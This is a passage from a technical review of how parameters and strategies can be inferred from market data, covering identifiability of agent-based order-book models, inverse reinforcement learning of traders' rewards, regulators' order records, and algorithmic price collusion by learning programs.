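where D_k is the distance for series k. F is below ε exactly when every D_k is. An average would allow a very good match on one series to compensate for a poor match on another. For D they use the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distributions rather than the largest gap. It gave a closer overall fit than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance on nine of ten simulated data sets.

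They tested the idea on α and μ, two of the parameters that Platt and Gebbie had found undetermined. They simulated an hour with known parameters, tried 10,000 combinations of α and μ, and added six series one at a time: the mid-price, the traded volume, the return, the gap between the best prices, and the volumes waiting at the best buying and selling prices. With the first four series, only the true combination remained within the tolerance. Adding copies of the mid-price multiplied by 2 and −2 had no effect, whereas adding volumes did. The return helps even though it comes from the same prices, presumably because it restores some of the information about their order.

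Platt and Gebbie may well be right that order matching hides submission rates in the price, but traces of those rates can remain elsewhere in the order book. The test was easy, however, because the researchers held the other four parameters at their true values. When they fitted all six parameters to ten simulated data sets, using all six series gave the best average match in seven of them. They scored the match on those same six series and did not report how close the fitted parameters were to the true values.

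Wang and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on non-identifiability falls exponentially with the number of series if each new series eliminates a larger share of the remaining parameter values than the earlier ones did on average (in the root-mean-square sense). This condition is hard to meet because, as they observe, later series usually eliminate less.

On real data, additional series can reveal a flaw in the model instead of narrowing down its parameters. The researchers fitted an hour of three-second data for one Shenzhen stock. Using volume and returns as well as the mid-price reduced the squared error of the simulated mid-price by 37.9 per cent. But all orders in their simulator are the same size, so it can reproduce real volumes only roughly. Because F equals the largest distance, the series that the model reproduces worst can determine the fit.

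### Identifying different reactions to news

Traders of one type may also differ from each other, and in July 2026 Ishbulatov (2026), in *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, proved when such differences are visible in aggregate data. In his model, news of size z leads a trader with sensitivity k to buy an amount g(kz). The function g levels off for large news, as tanh does. An outsider sees only the average response,

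A(z) = average of g(kz) over all traders.

Suppose g is tanh, half the traders have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other half 1.5. For news of size 1, the average response is (0.46 + 0.91)/2, or 0.68. If every trader had the average sensitivity of 1, the response would be 0.76. Ishbulatov proves that a mixed population always responds less than a uniform one with the same average sensitivity. He also proves that, if g is known, the exact response curve for small news determines the whole distribution of sensitivities. With real data the curve is never exact. For news of size 0.1, the responses of the two populations differ by only a quarter of one per cent, so a researcher would need large news events to see the difference.

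If researchers know the shape of such a curve but not its scale, they cannot tell how many traders ignore the news. A market with 1,000 traders of whom 800 react produces the same order flow as one with 800 traders who all react. Researchers can still recover how sensitivity varies among the traders who react.

If g is unknown, even that cannot be recovered. An investigator could take the average curve in the example to be the response of every single trader, and no observation of A would contradict her. But the two accounts lead to different predictions. If a new rule drove out the most sensitive traders, the average response to news of size 1 would fall from 0.68 to 0.46 in the mixed population, but stay at 0.68 in the uniform one because all its traders are equally sensitive. Ishbulatov proves more generally that no method based only on observational data can reliably predict the effect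 of a change in sensitivity, however much data it uses, unless it assumes a form for g.

These results are mathematical, with no simulations or market data, and they cover only one trait. If traders differ in loss aversion and in their tendency to follow the crowd as well, one response curve may not separate the traits. Ishbulatov suggests using a different kind of event for each trait.

### A protocol for testing identification

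A researcher can turn these lessons into a series of tests. The first is to simulate markets with known parameters and check whether the calibration method recovers them. The method should get the same kind and amount of data as the real market provides. If it does no better than always guessing the middle of each parameter's range, there is no reason to trust its estimates for a real market.

On the real data, she should restart the search from many random points and compare the spread of the answers with that of the starting points, as in the table above. She should then re-evaluate all the final answers with many more simulations, using the same random numbers for each. If the answers disagree but fit equally well, the data do not determine the parameters. If some fit clearly worse, those searches got stuck, and a better algorithm may help. Agreement alone does not show that the data determine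 the parameters, since all the runs may have stopped at the same limit or in the same local minimum.

To profile a parameter, the researcher fixes it at a series of values, refits all the others at each value and plots the smallest distance found. *Tumorigenesis and axons regulation for the pancreatic cancer* (2022), which fits a model of tumour growth, tries 20 values across each parameter's range and takes a flat profile as a sign of structural non-identifiability. A curved profile gives an interval for the parameter, as in *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* (2023), which uses likelihood profiles to judge practical identifiability. If the distance J uses the inverse covariance matrix of the statistics as W, an approximate 95 per cent interval contains the values whose J is within 3.84 of the minimum.

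Refitting the other parameters is essential. In the first example, if the researcher varies the share of trend followers but holds the strength of their reaction at 1.0, 1,000 returns would lead her to conclude that the share is between 14 and 26 per cent. If she refits the strength for each share, a share of 40 per cent fits perfectly with a strength of 0.5, and a share of 80 per cent with 0.25, so the profile is flat. Platt and Gebbie's surfaces and Wang and colleagues' grid both hold the remaining parameters fixed. They can show that a parameter is undetermined, but a sharp minimum in them is not proof that it is determined, because the minimum could disappear once the other parameters are refitted.

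A profile can also look flat because the record is short. The researcher can check for this by profiling a much longer simulated series. In the second example, the profile for the number of traders would begin to curve after several hundred thousand returns, but the profile for the share of trend followers would stay flat however long the series was. The main obstacle is computing time. Profiling six parameters at 20 values each requires 120 searches, which would take 35 days at the seven hours per search that Platt and Gebbie needed on a 32-processor workstation.

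If a profile is flat, the next step is to add a type of data that depends directly on the parameter. Volume did this for the number of traders. Orders tagged by trader would do it for the share of trend followers, because an investigator could count how many accounts tend to buy after the price has risen. More detail does not always help, as Borile and colleagues found with a simple model of opinions. In the model, two people meet at random, and their opinions move closer together if they are already similar enough. One parameter sets how similar the opinions must be, and another sets how far they move. The observer knows everyone's initial opinion, who met whom and which meetings brought opinions closer. As the record grows, the estimate of the required similarity becomes accurate, but the estimate of the movement stays too high. For some parameter values, several different pairs of estimates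 are local maxima of the likelihood. The movement affects the data only indirectly, through later opinions that the observer does not see.

The earlier tests all assume that the model is right, so the last one fits it to data from a different model. Platt and Gebbie attribute the persistence of buy orders in real markets to traders who split one large order into many small ones. The Preis model contains no such traders, yet calibration reproduced the persistence by raising ΔS. A researcher could simulate a market in which traders split their orders, then fit the Preis model to it. If the fit is good and the estimated ΔS is high, a high ΔS in real data could mean either drifting demand or split orders. For a regulator, the test should include a simulated market whose dealers coordinate their quotes, to find out which parameter estimates change because of the coordination and whether any of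 the checks shows that the model is wrong.

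## Recovering the strategies of particular traders or groups

A regulator usually wants to know which strategies are in use, how common they are and who uses them. Prices do not identify traders, so a regulator can at best infer the first two from prices. Orders tagged by trader can help show who uses each strategy.

### Estimating the mix of strategies from prices

The minority game is a simple model of a market. In each round every trader buys or sells, and those on the less crowded side win. A strategy is a table that gives an action for every possible recent history of price moves. If traders remember two moves, there are four possible histories, from up-up to down-down, and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. In the version that Gupta, Hauser and Johnson (2007) use in *Inferring the Composition of a Trader Population in a Financial Market*, each trader has two strategies and plays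 whichever would have done better recently.

They call each pair of strategies a type and estimate how much weight each type has in the market. The price change z in one period is

z = h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + h_N x_N + noise,

where xᵢ is the weight of type i, which cannot be negative, and hᵢ is +1 if that type buys and −1 if it sells. Past prices determine every hᵢ, so only the weights are unknown. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, predicts the next price change from the current weights and then shifts weight towards the types that were on the right side. It also updates a covariance matrix, which shows how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related.

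Suppose two types each have an estimated weight of 1 with variance 1, and the noise has variance 2. The first type buys and the second sells, so the filter predicts no change in price. If the price rises by 1, the weights become 1.25 and 0.75. The variance of the difference between the weights falls from 2 to 1, but the variance of their sum stays at 2, because the price gives information only about the difference when the types trade in opposite directions. If they always traded in the same direction, the data would determine only the sum.

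The problem is much worse with many types. A memory of four moves gives 16 possible histories and 65,536 strategies. If every trader kept to one strategy, the expected price change would depend only on the history, so even an endless price record would determine only 16 numbers, one for each history. If each trader switches between two strategies, the data are more informative, but the number of types rises to 2,147,450,880.

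Gupta and colleagues applied the method to hourly dollar–yen exchange rates from 1993 and 1994. They drew five types at random, estimated their weights, repeated this 100 times and averaged the forecasts. They considered at most 500 of the two billion types, so the weights cannot describe who was trading. The covariance matrix does not reflect this limitation, because it is calculated in each run as if the five types were the only ones. The forecast errors also remained biased after a correction meant to remove the bias. Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the minority game is a good model of the exchange rate.

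### Predicting the direction of the Nasdaq

Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games Using Genetic Algorithms*, tested their reconstructed traders by using them to forecast the Nasdaq Composite. They fixed the number of traders, the traders' memory and the number of strategies each one held. A genetic algorithm then searched for the set of strategies whose simulated market best matched the index's recent daily returns, for example over 25 days. They ran the search ten times and used the resulting populations of traders to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day. They repeated this for 606 days between 1976 and 2009.

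They tried five games. In one, traders win by being in the minority, and in another, by being in the majority. Two more delay the reward by one period, and the last has equal numbers of minority and majority players. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Game | All 606 days | 202 trending days | 404 other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55 | 57 | 53 |
| Majority | 57 | 66 | 53 |
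| Delayed minority | 54 | 58 | 52 |
| Delayed majority | 57 | 67 | 52 |
| Mixed | 56 | 67 | 51 |

For each game, at most 2 per cent of 1,000 random guessing strategies did better over all days. The predictions were for days not used in the search, so the models had found some pattern that lasted at least until the next day, rather than merely fitting noise.

The pattern was mostly the trend itself. Wiesinger and colleagues call a rising period trending if it has at least twice as many rising days as falling ones, and a falling period trending if the reverse is true. Betting on the trend in these periods is therefore right about two-thirds of the time, as often as the best game. A forecaster could not have known that a trend would last, but could have predicted that each day's move would go in the most common direction of the previous 25. If each day independently followed the trend with a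 probability of two-thirds, this rule would be right about 65 per cent of the time, without any model of traders. Outside the trending periods, none of the five games beat random guessing at the 5 per cent significance level.

The forecasts are also weak evidence of what motivated the traders. Minority and majority players have opposite incentives, yet both games predicted better than chance. Wiesinger and colleagues suggest that the minority game captures short corrections within a trend. They may be right, but a search over many strategies could also find a set that reproduces a recent trend whatever the players' incentives. Comparing the ten populations for each day could have shown whether the searches found the same strategies each time, but the researchers report only how well the populations predicted.

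Even perfect forecasts would not be enough to identify the traders' strategies. As in the earlier example, a market with a few strong trend followers and one with many weak ones can produce identical prices, and therefore identical forecasts. Forecasts can distinguish two accounts of the traders only if the accounts imply different values for the data being forecast. Discriminator-based calibration, which adjusts the numbers of traders of given types, has the same limitation.

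Individual orders contain more information than prices, even when the traders are anonymous. *Latent segmentation of stock trading strategies using multi-modal imitation learning* proposes a neural network that separates trading strategies using only public, unlabelled market data. But without traders' names, nobody can check whether a strategy the network finds corresponds to a real trader.

### Inferring what a trader is trying to achieve

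When orders are tagged by trader, a researcher can follow one trader across situations. Inverse reinforcement learning uses these records to look for a reward function that would make the trader's observed actions optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a score to each situation or action.

The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action, a discount factor γ for future rewards, and the reward function r. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with r and looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns actions to states. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed pairs of states and actions and looks for r. If the reward depends only on the state, the observed policy π is optimal when

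(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here P_π contains the transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a those under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹r is the trader's expected total discounted reward from each state. The condition therefore means that switching to another action for one step never leads to a better state on average.

Suppose a trader holds either one share or none, can choose either position for the next period, and always chooses none. The condition then reduces to r(none) ≥ r(one share). Rewards of 1 for none and 0 for one share satisfy it, as do rewards of 100 and 0, so a trader who slightly dislikes holding shares would behave identically to one who strongly dislikes it. Setting both rewards to zero also satisfies the condition, because every action is optimal for a trader who is indifferent between them.

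Some of this ambiguity remains even if the observer sees the trader's action in every state. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is because, over an endless sequence, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no later action can change. For example, if Φ is the market value of the trader's holdings, rewarding cash flows leads to the same optimal policy as rewarding cash flows plus the discounted change in the value of the holdings.

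An inferred reward also shows only that a trader behaves as if they were maximizing it. *Market Self-Learning of Signals, Impact and Optimal Trading* (2018) estimates a trader's risk aversion from their orders by assuming a simple quadratic utility function, but notes that traders may not think in such terms.

For collusion, the ambiguity concerns what a regulator wants to know. Suppose both firms in the two-firm market from the opening section keep charging 6. One of them may be maximising the firms' joint profit, or its own profit because it expects its rival to punish a price cut. If each unit costs 3, it may simply be maximising its current profit. Assessing the second explanation requires knowing how the rival would react to a cut, but the data do not contain that reaction if neither firm cuts its price. Assessing the third requires knowing the firm's cost, which some methods described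 later infer from regret.

### How the methods choose among rewards

The original linear method chooses the reward that maximizes the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty for large rewards. This usually rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but traders' actual rewards need not maximize that difference.

Maximum-entropy methods assume that traders usually choose the best action. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the long-run value of the action. If selling and holding are the only actions, a trader sells 73 per cent of the time when selling is worth 1 more than holding, and 95 per cent of the time when it is worth 3 more. The frequency of actions therefore shows how strong a preference is, and zero rewards no longer explain the data, because they would make all actions equally likely. But a trader with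 a strong preference and unreliable software would appear to have a weak preference. The data still don't determine the Φ terms either, since these change Q by the same amount for every action in a state.

A Gaussian-process method adds the assumption that similar states have similar rewards, so it can estimate rewards for states the trader seldom or never encountered. Those estimates depend mainly on the assumed similarity, not on the trader's actions.

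### Tests in simulated order books

In a simulation the researchers know the true reward, so they can test the methods directly. Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, simulated a book with one buying and one selling price, three simple traders and one expert. In one version, the expert's reward is the number of orders it fills. In the other, the reward is

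r = 1 − exp(−α(n − β|i|)),

where n is the number of orders filled, i is the expert's inventory, and α and β set its caution. The researchers gave each method between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations, each at most five steps long.

A linear maximum-entropy method, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network all did fairly well when the true reward was linear. With the exponential reward, the Gaussian process and the neural network did much better than the linear method, and the neural network was the most accurate when there were many demonstrations. Roa-Vicens and colleagues measured accuracy by how much reward the expert would lose by following the policy that the inferred reward implies, because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A good score therefore shows that the inferred reward leads to good decisions in that market, but it may still differ from the expert's own reward.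 The methods were also given the exact transition probabilities, which are unknown for a real market.

A second experiment, *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues, 2019), dropped that advantage. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the order book of Tencent shares, using 60 trading days from early 2018. They then trained three expert traders in this artificial market and recorded 100 sequences of 1,000 actions from each. An adversarial method alternated between generating actions from its current reward estimate and learning to distinguish them from the expert's. The method was meant to find a reward that would remain valid when market conditions changed, so the researchers tested the resulting policies on 20 later days.

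In new conditions, the policies earned 48 and 51 per cent of what the two best experts earned, and 85 per cent of what the weakest did. A method that copied actions without estimating a reward earned 31, 38 and 69 per cent. Estimating rewards therefore helped, but the policies still earned only about half as much as the two best experts, even with 100,000 actions from each to learn from.

### Recognising real accounts

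In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues used a month of real order records that included account and trader numbers. The orders were for the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index that roughly 10,000 accounts traded each day. The model's 243 states come from classing five variables as low, neutral or high. These are the trader's inventory and the balance of buying and selling volume at each of four levels of the order book. The trader's possible actions are to place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or to buy or sell at the market price.

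The researchers split the trading of the ten largest accounts into two-hour windows, 80 per account, and estimated a reward function for each window. They then trained a classifier to tell two accounts apart by their rewards, using 60 windows per account for training and 20 for testing. Averaged over all pairs, it was right 96.5 per cent of the time with the Gaussian-process method and 60.4 per cent with the linear one, where guessing would give 50. (The paper's conclusion puts the improvement at 6 per cent, which does not match these results.)

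Recognising one account among many is harder than telling two apart. If errors in different pairs were independent, an account would win all nine of its comparisons only about 73 per cent of the time. The two windows from each morning also share an hour, as do the two from each afternoon. If the windows were split randomly into training and test sets, about three-quarters of the test windows would share an hour of orders with a training window, which probably makes the accuracy look better than it would be on a new day.

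More importantly, the test requires only that an account's estimated rewards be distinctive and stable. A reward function that consistently misdescribes a trader's aims would work just as well. The result is good evidence that traders have recognisable habits, but much weaker evidence about their objectives.

Separating high-frequency traders from others requires labels, which the E-Mini data lacked. Existing rules by Kirilenko and co-authors classify accounts by volume and inventory, with high-frequency traders, for example, trading a lot but holding little. Yang, Qiao and colleagues had to relax one of the rules' limits because it put almost all the largest accounts in a residual class of "opportunistic" traders. Even with the looser limit, only 36 per cent of 120 busy accounts stayed in one class throughout the four weeks.

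When the researchers grouped the ten largest accounts by their Gaussian-process rewards, three separated from the other seven. The same three had stood out when the researchers inspected charts of volume and end-of-day positions by eye. The linear method and the rules each missed one of the three. In a second group of ten accounts, both reward methods agreed with the charts, while the rules misplaced one account. This is modest support, because the charts are not true labels and inventory is also part of the model. *Behavior based learning in identifying high frequency trading* reports more than 90 per cent accuracy in separating high-frequency trading from other strategies. That test had known labels, but it used a simulated E-Mini market whose strategies the researchers had programmed.

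### What trading regulators can see

Some authorities already hold tagged orders. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange sends records like those for the E-Mini to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. The Consolidated Audit Trail covers US shares and listed options. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it captures customer and order information to give regulators timely access to trading data.

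In January 2026 the commission changed the rules on customer information in these records with its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan*. Brokers no longer have to report names, addresses or tax numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*, but customer identifiers remain, so regulators can still link a customer's trades. In November 2026 the commission proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

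Orders tagged by account largely solve the problem of counting traders. Platt and Gebbie could hardly narrow down the number of fast traders by fitting their model to prices, but an investigator with account records can count them once she has defined "fast trader". Under the relaxed rules, the E-Mini data contained an average of 38 high-frequency accounts a day. But a firm may use several accounts or run several programs through one, and an account that looks risky in one market may be hedged in another.

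The records also show whether particular traders' actions are correlated, which may not be visible in prices or in separate studies of each trader. This matters for schemes like the one in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, where only the dependence between the bids is suspicious. But two dealers who are not colluding may still withdraw their orders at the same moment because both saw the same imbalance in the order book. An investigator can account for this by comparing their behaviour in similar market conditions, but cannot rule out a shared signal missing from the records, such as a news feed.

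Tagging adds little for online sellers, because each posted price already shows who charged it. A competition authority still doesn't know the seller's costs, the demand it faces, or how it would have responded to price cuts that never happened.

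## Modelling traders and sellers that learn

The methods described so far search for a fixed rule, but a learning program changes its rule as it gains experience. Most research on such programs uses Q-learning in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms price with Q-learning, so this research is more a historical starting point than a picture of current practice.

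### Q-learning in a simulated duopoly

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each customer buys one of them or neither. With prices p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 measures how different the products are, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The one-shot Nash price is about 1.473, at which each firm earns 0.2229. The monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.925, at which each earns 0.3375. The programs choose from 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price.

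The collusion index places the average profit π between these benchmarks:

Δ = (π − π_Nash) / (π_monopoly − π_Nash).

If both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.3230, so Δ = 0.1001/0.1146, or about 0.87. The price is only 68 per cent of the way from Nash to monopoly, but Δ is higher because profit changes little near the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues' average Δ of 0.85 is therefore compatible with the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which prices rose about two-thirds of the way.

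A Q-learning program keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each price it can charge. The state is last period's pair of prices, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry Q(s, p) estimates the long-run profit from charging p in state s. When the program does so, earns π and arrives in state s′, it replaces the entry with

(1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)],

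where α is the learning rate, δ is the weight on the next period's profit, and the maximum is over the 15 prices p′ available in the new state.

Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and do so again. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95, and let the entry for 1.78 be 6.00, the highest in its row. The new entry is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.323 + 0.95 × 6.00), or about 6.003. If nothing else changes, it keeps rising towards 0.323/0.05 = 6.46, the value of earning 0.323 every period for ever. The other 3,374 entries don't change, so the program learns nothing directly about prices it doesn't try.

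The researchers make it try them by having it pick a random price with probability e^(−βt) in period t, and otherwise the price with the highest entry. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, two-thirds of prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and 2 per cent after a million, so learning is slow. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the rules took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or 97 years at one price an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reach collusive prices much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

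### What learning changes for inference

A price record from the learning phase mixes prices set under many rules. While both programs still choose mostly at random, firm 1's price is almost unrelated to firm 2's previous price. Once both have settled on constant prices, there is no variation to study. A researcher could therefore miss a program's response to its rival's price in both phases, even if its final rule includes a strong one.

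The final rule also depends on chance. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions that differed only in their random numbers. In 28 per cent, both firms settled on the same constant price. In 37 per cent they settled on constant but different prices, in 24 per cent they alternated between two pairs of prices, and in the rest they went through longer cycles. Average profits were similar across these groups, with an index between 0.79 and 0.87 in each. Even among sessions that settled on the same prices, the programs' rules for pricing in other states shared no recognisable pattern.

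So calibrating α and β only identifies settings that can each lead to a range of strategies. The profit level hardly narrows down the settings either. Across 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average profit index varied only from about 0.70 to 0.90, while the index had a standard deviation of 0.11 between sessions with identical settings.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why learning programs end up charging high prices. The explanations differ in how the programs would respond if a rival cut its price.

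### Learned punishment of price cuts

Calvano and colleagues argue that each program learns that a price cut is unprofitable because the rival will respond with its own. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period. The most profitable cut, to about 1.61, raises a firm's profit to 0.355 for one period. When the researchers forced such cuts, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the firm that cut first also ended up near 1.54. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250. That is 0.073 less than before the cut, a loss more than twice the initial gain, and prices take several more periods to recover.

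Programs that could not profit from such a scheme priced much lower. Those without memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the coarse price grid would explain. When δ was 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, the index was 0.16, of which the grid alone could account for 0.12. The index rose a little when δ fell further, which the researchers attribute to a change in the effective speed of learning. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

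They also calculated that the settled programs gave up about 0.2 per cent of their long-run profit by not using the best reply to their rival. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a longer deviation would raise profit by 17.5 per cent, which puts this estimate in doubt.

The textbook punishment is the grim trigger, in which a single price cut leads to permanently low prices. Chica and colleagues give conditions on the learned table under which Q-learning produces it, but it never occurred in Calvano and colleagues' sessions. A likely reason is that programs that experiment cut their prices by accident, and under a grim trigger one such cut would keep both programs' prices low permanently.

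### Exploration errors and lock-in

High prices can also persist because the programs explored too little. Suppose every entry in both tables starts at zero, and both programs happen to charge 1.78 throughout the experimental phase. The entry for 1.78 becomes positive because that price earns a profit, while the other 14 stay at zero. When experimentation ends, both programs choose the price with the highest entry, so they keep charging 1.78 even though 1.61, which neither has tried, would earn more.

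Chica and colleagues use this path to prove that lock-in has a positive probability, and they compute a lower bound for it, which can be very small. Two programs choosing purely at random among 15 prices would both charge 1.78 three times in a row about once in 11 million attempts. The programs in the proof have better odds because they favour prices that have already earned something, but the theorem still shows only that lock-in can happen, not that it is common. The same argument works for any price that earns a profit, so two programs could also lock in the competitive one.

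Experiments suggest that the problem is not rare. Waltman and Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms restricted output, and restricted it even more when they had no memory and so could not punish each other. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those firms had failed to learn the best strategy. Chica and colleagues cite Abada and Lambin, who in 2023 traced seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration. Chica and colleagues also adopt a distinction from later work by Calvano and co-authors, in which collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it and spurious if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

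### Correlated estimation errors

If pricing programs try the same prices at the same time, they can misjudge what each price earns even after trying them all. Suppose the two firms in the no-cost market from the opening section can charge only 4 or 6. If each program charges 6 half of the time, independently of the other, a price of 6 earns 30 on average and a price of 4 earns 36, so both learn to charge 4. If they always switch together, a price of 6 earns 36 and a price of 4 earns 32, so both learn to charge 6. In that case, neither ever observes the 40 it could earn by charging 4 while the other charges 6.

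Identical pricing programs can come to choose the same prices without observing each other's. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes a result by Hansen, Misra and Pai for a market without noise. Both firms use the same bandit algorithm, which keeps one profit estimate for each price and does not use rivals' prices. After two rounds the two programs' estimates are identical, so they choose the same price from the third round on. Later work by Douglas and co-authors extends this result to every deterministic algorithm of this kind, provided both firms use the same one.

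Programs that explore at random can become coupled too. Banchio and Mantegazza found that programs that learn slowly and seldom explore develop correlated errors in their estimates and repeatedly return to high prices. But the coupling can disappear when the learning rate follows a different rule, and Baek and colleagues point to another class of bandit algorithms that provably converges to the Nash price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) likewise rules out collusion for the type of learner named in its title. A regulator therefore cannot conclude that prices will be high just because sellers use learning software.

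### Demand estimates that omit rivals

Many firms use a simpler method than reinforcement learning. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, and update the curve as new sales come in. Baek and colleagues show that this can raise prices to the monopoly level if the demand curve leaves out competitors' prices.

In the same two-firm market, firm 1 sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. If the rival's price has always moved one for one with firm 1's, firm 1 sees sales of 12 − p₁. It concludes that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by one unit, but sales would fall by two if the rival did not follow. The best price on the fitted curve is 6, the monopoly price. If the rival's price moves half as much as firm 1's, the fitted slope is −1.5, and two firms that both make this mistake settle at 4.80. If the prices are unrelated, the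 firms settle at the Nash price of 4.

In earlier studies, this error produced high prices only when there was some explicit link between the firms, such as correlated experiments. In Baek and colleagues' model, the firms begin with independent random prices and the correlation arises later. If both start with prices well below the Nash price, each firm's fitted curve leads it to raise its price. As the two prices rise together, each firm sees its sales hold up surprisingly well, and both raise prices further. When the starting prices vary little around a common average and the process runs long enough, an average below the Nash price leads to the monopoly price, and an average between the Nash and monopoly prices stays where it is. In the example, firms that start around 3 end up at 6, and firms that start around 5 remain at 5.

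With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible combinations of average starting prices lead to prices above the Nash level. Simulations based on estimated demand for apartments in Greater Boston gave similar results, and prices rose quickly. Baek and colleagues set costs so that actual rents equalled the Nash benchmark, so the simulations cannot show whether Boston landlords already overcharge. The result also depends on the random pricing ending. In two other 2026 studies that Baek and colleagues discuss, firms kept varying their prices independently, and prices converged to the Nash level.

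### Informed traders in a simulated securities market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies programs that trade on private information. In each period, a new asset pays out a value v, which is 1 on average. Two or more speculators know v before they trade. Noise traders send random orders with standard deviation σ_u. "Information-insensitive" investors buy more when the price is low, whatever v is, and ξ measures how strongly they respond to the price. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets the price p, weighing its inventory costs against pricing errors. A speculator who orders x units earns (v − p)x.

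Larger orders push the price towards v and reduce everyone's profit per unit. If each unit ordered moves the price by λ, two competing speculators each order (v − 1)/(3λ), while in a cartel each would order (v − 1)/(4λ). By trading a quarter less, each earns 12.5 per cent more. The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the cartel profit, so an index of 1 represents a much smaller rise in profit here than in the pricing game, where the monopoly profit is 51 per cent above the Nash profit.

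Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. They describe such programs as widely used in practice, but Bichler and colleagues disagree. Each program's state consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. The programs' trading rules took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, but firms would not have to do this learning in a live market, since hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first.

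With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs reach an index of about 0.75, or profits roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level. They do this with a price trigger, under which each program trades cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately with the asset's value. After a stronger movement, which suggests that somebody placed larger orders, it trades aggressively.

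The programs learn this rule without modelling their rivals. Early on, when orders are random, aggressive trading earns the most, so all the programs adopt it. They then compete away the profit, and the estimated value of aggressive orders falls. Through occasional experiments, the programs learn that cautious orders do better after a moderate price movement. Once they all trade cautiously after moderate movements, price movements stay moderate. After a strong movement, aggressive orders are still the best choice, and this works as a punishment.

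When the researchers shocked the price, a small shock caused no response on average. Larger shocks of very different sizes all led to similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the period after that. The strongest evidence is that the index fell to zero when the researchers removed the last price from the programs' state.

When there is a lot of noise, the price reveals little about what the other speculators did, so the trigger no longer works. Yet the index is high again, because all the programs share a learning bias. Suppose a large order earns 1.0 on average and a small one 0.9. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, it pays too much and may lower its estimate for the large order to 0.7. It then switches to small orders and seldom tests the large one again, so the error remains. If luck instead raises the estimate to 1.3, the program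 keeps placing large orders and the estimate returns to 1.0. Only underestimates last, and because large orders are more exposed to noise, the programs abandon them too readily, which raises profits for all of them. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning.

The same happens at any level of noise when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on pricing the asset correctly, and speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information. This leaves the price too uninformative to serve as a trigger.

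| | Price trigger | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Response to a rival's larger order | More aggressive trading | None |
| More noise | Lowers the index | Raises the index |
| More weight on future profits | Raises the index | Has little effect |
| More speculators | Lowers the index, from four speculators on | Lowers the index |

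Both mechanisms make prices less informative and markets less liquid. A regulator might prevent price triggers by limiting the programs' memory, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could make over-pruning worse.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent. For the price trigger, this dispute is mainly about words, since economists have long used "tacit collusion" for schemes that work without an agreement. The objection is much stronger for over-pruning, where nobody enforces anything and a speculator could gain by trading more. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not be collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but argue that it harms the market in much the same way.

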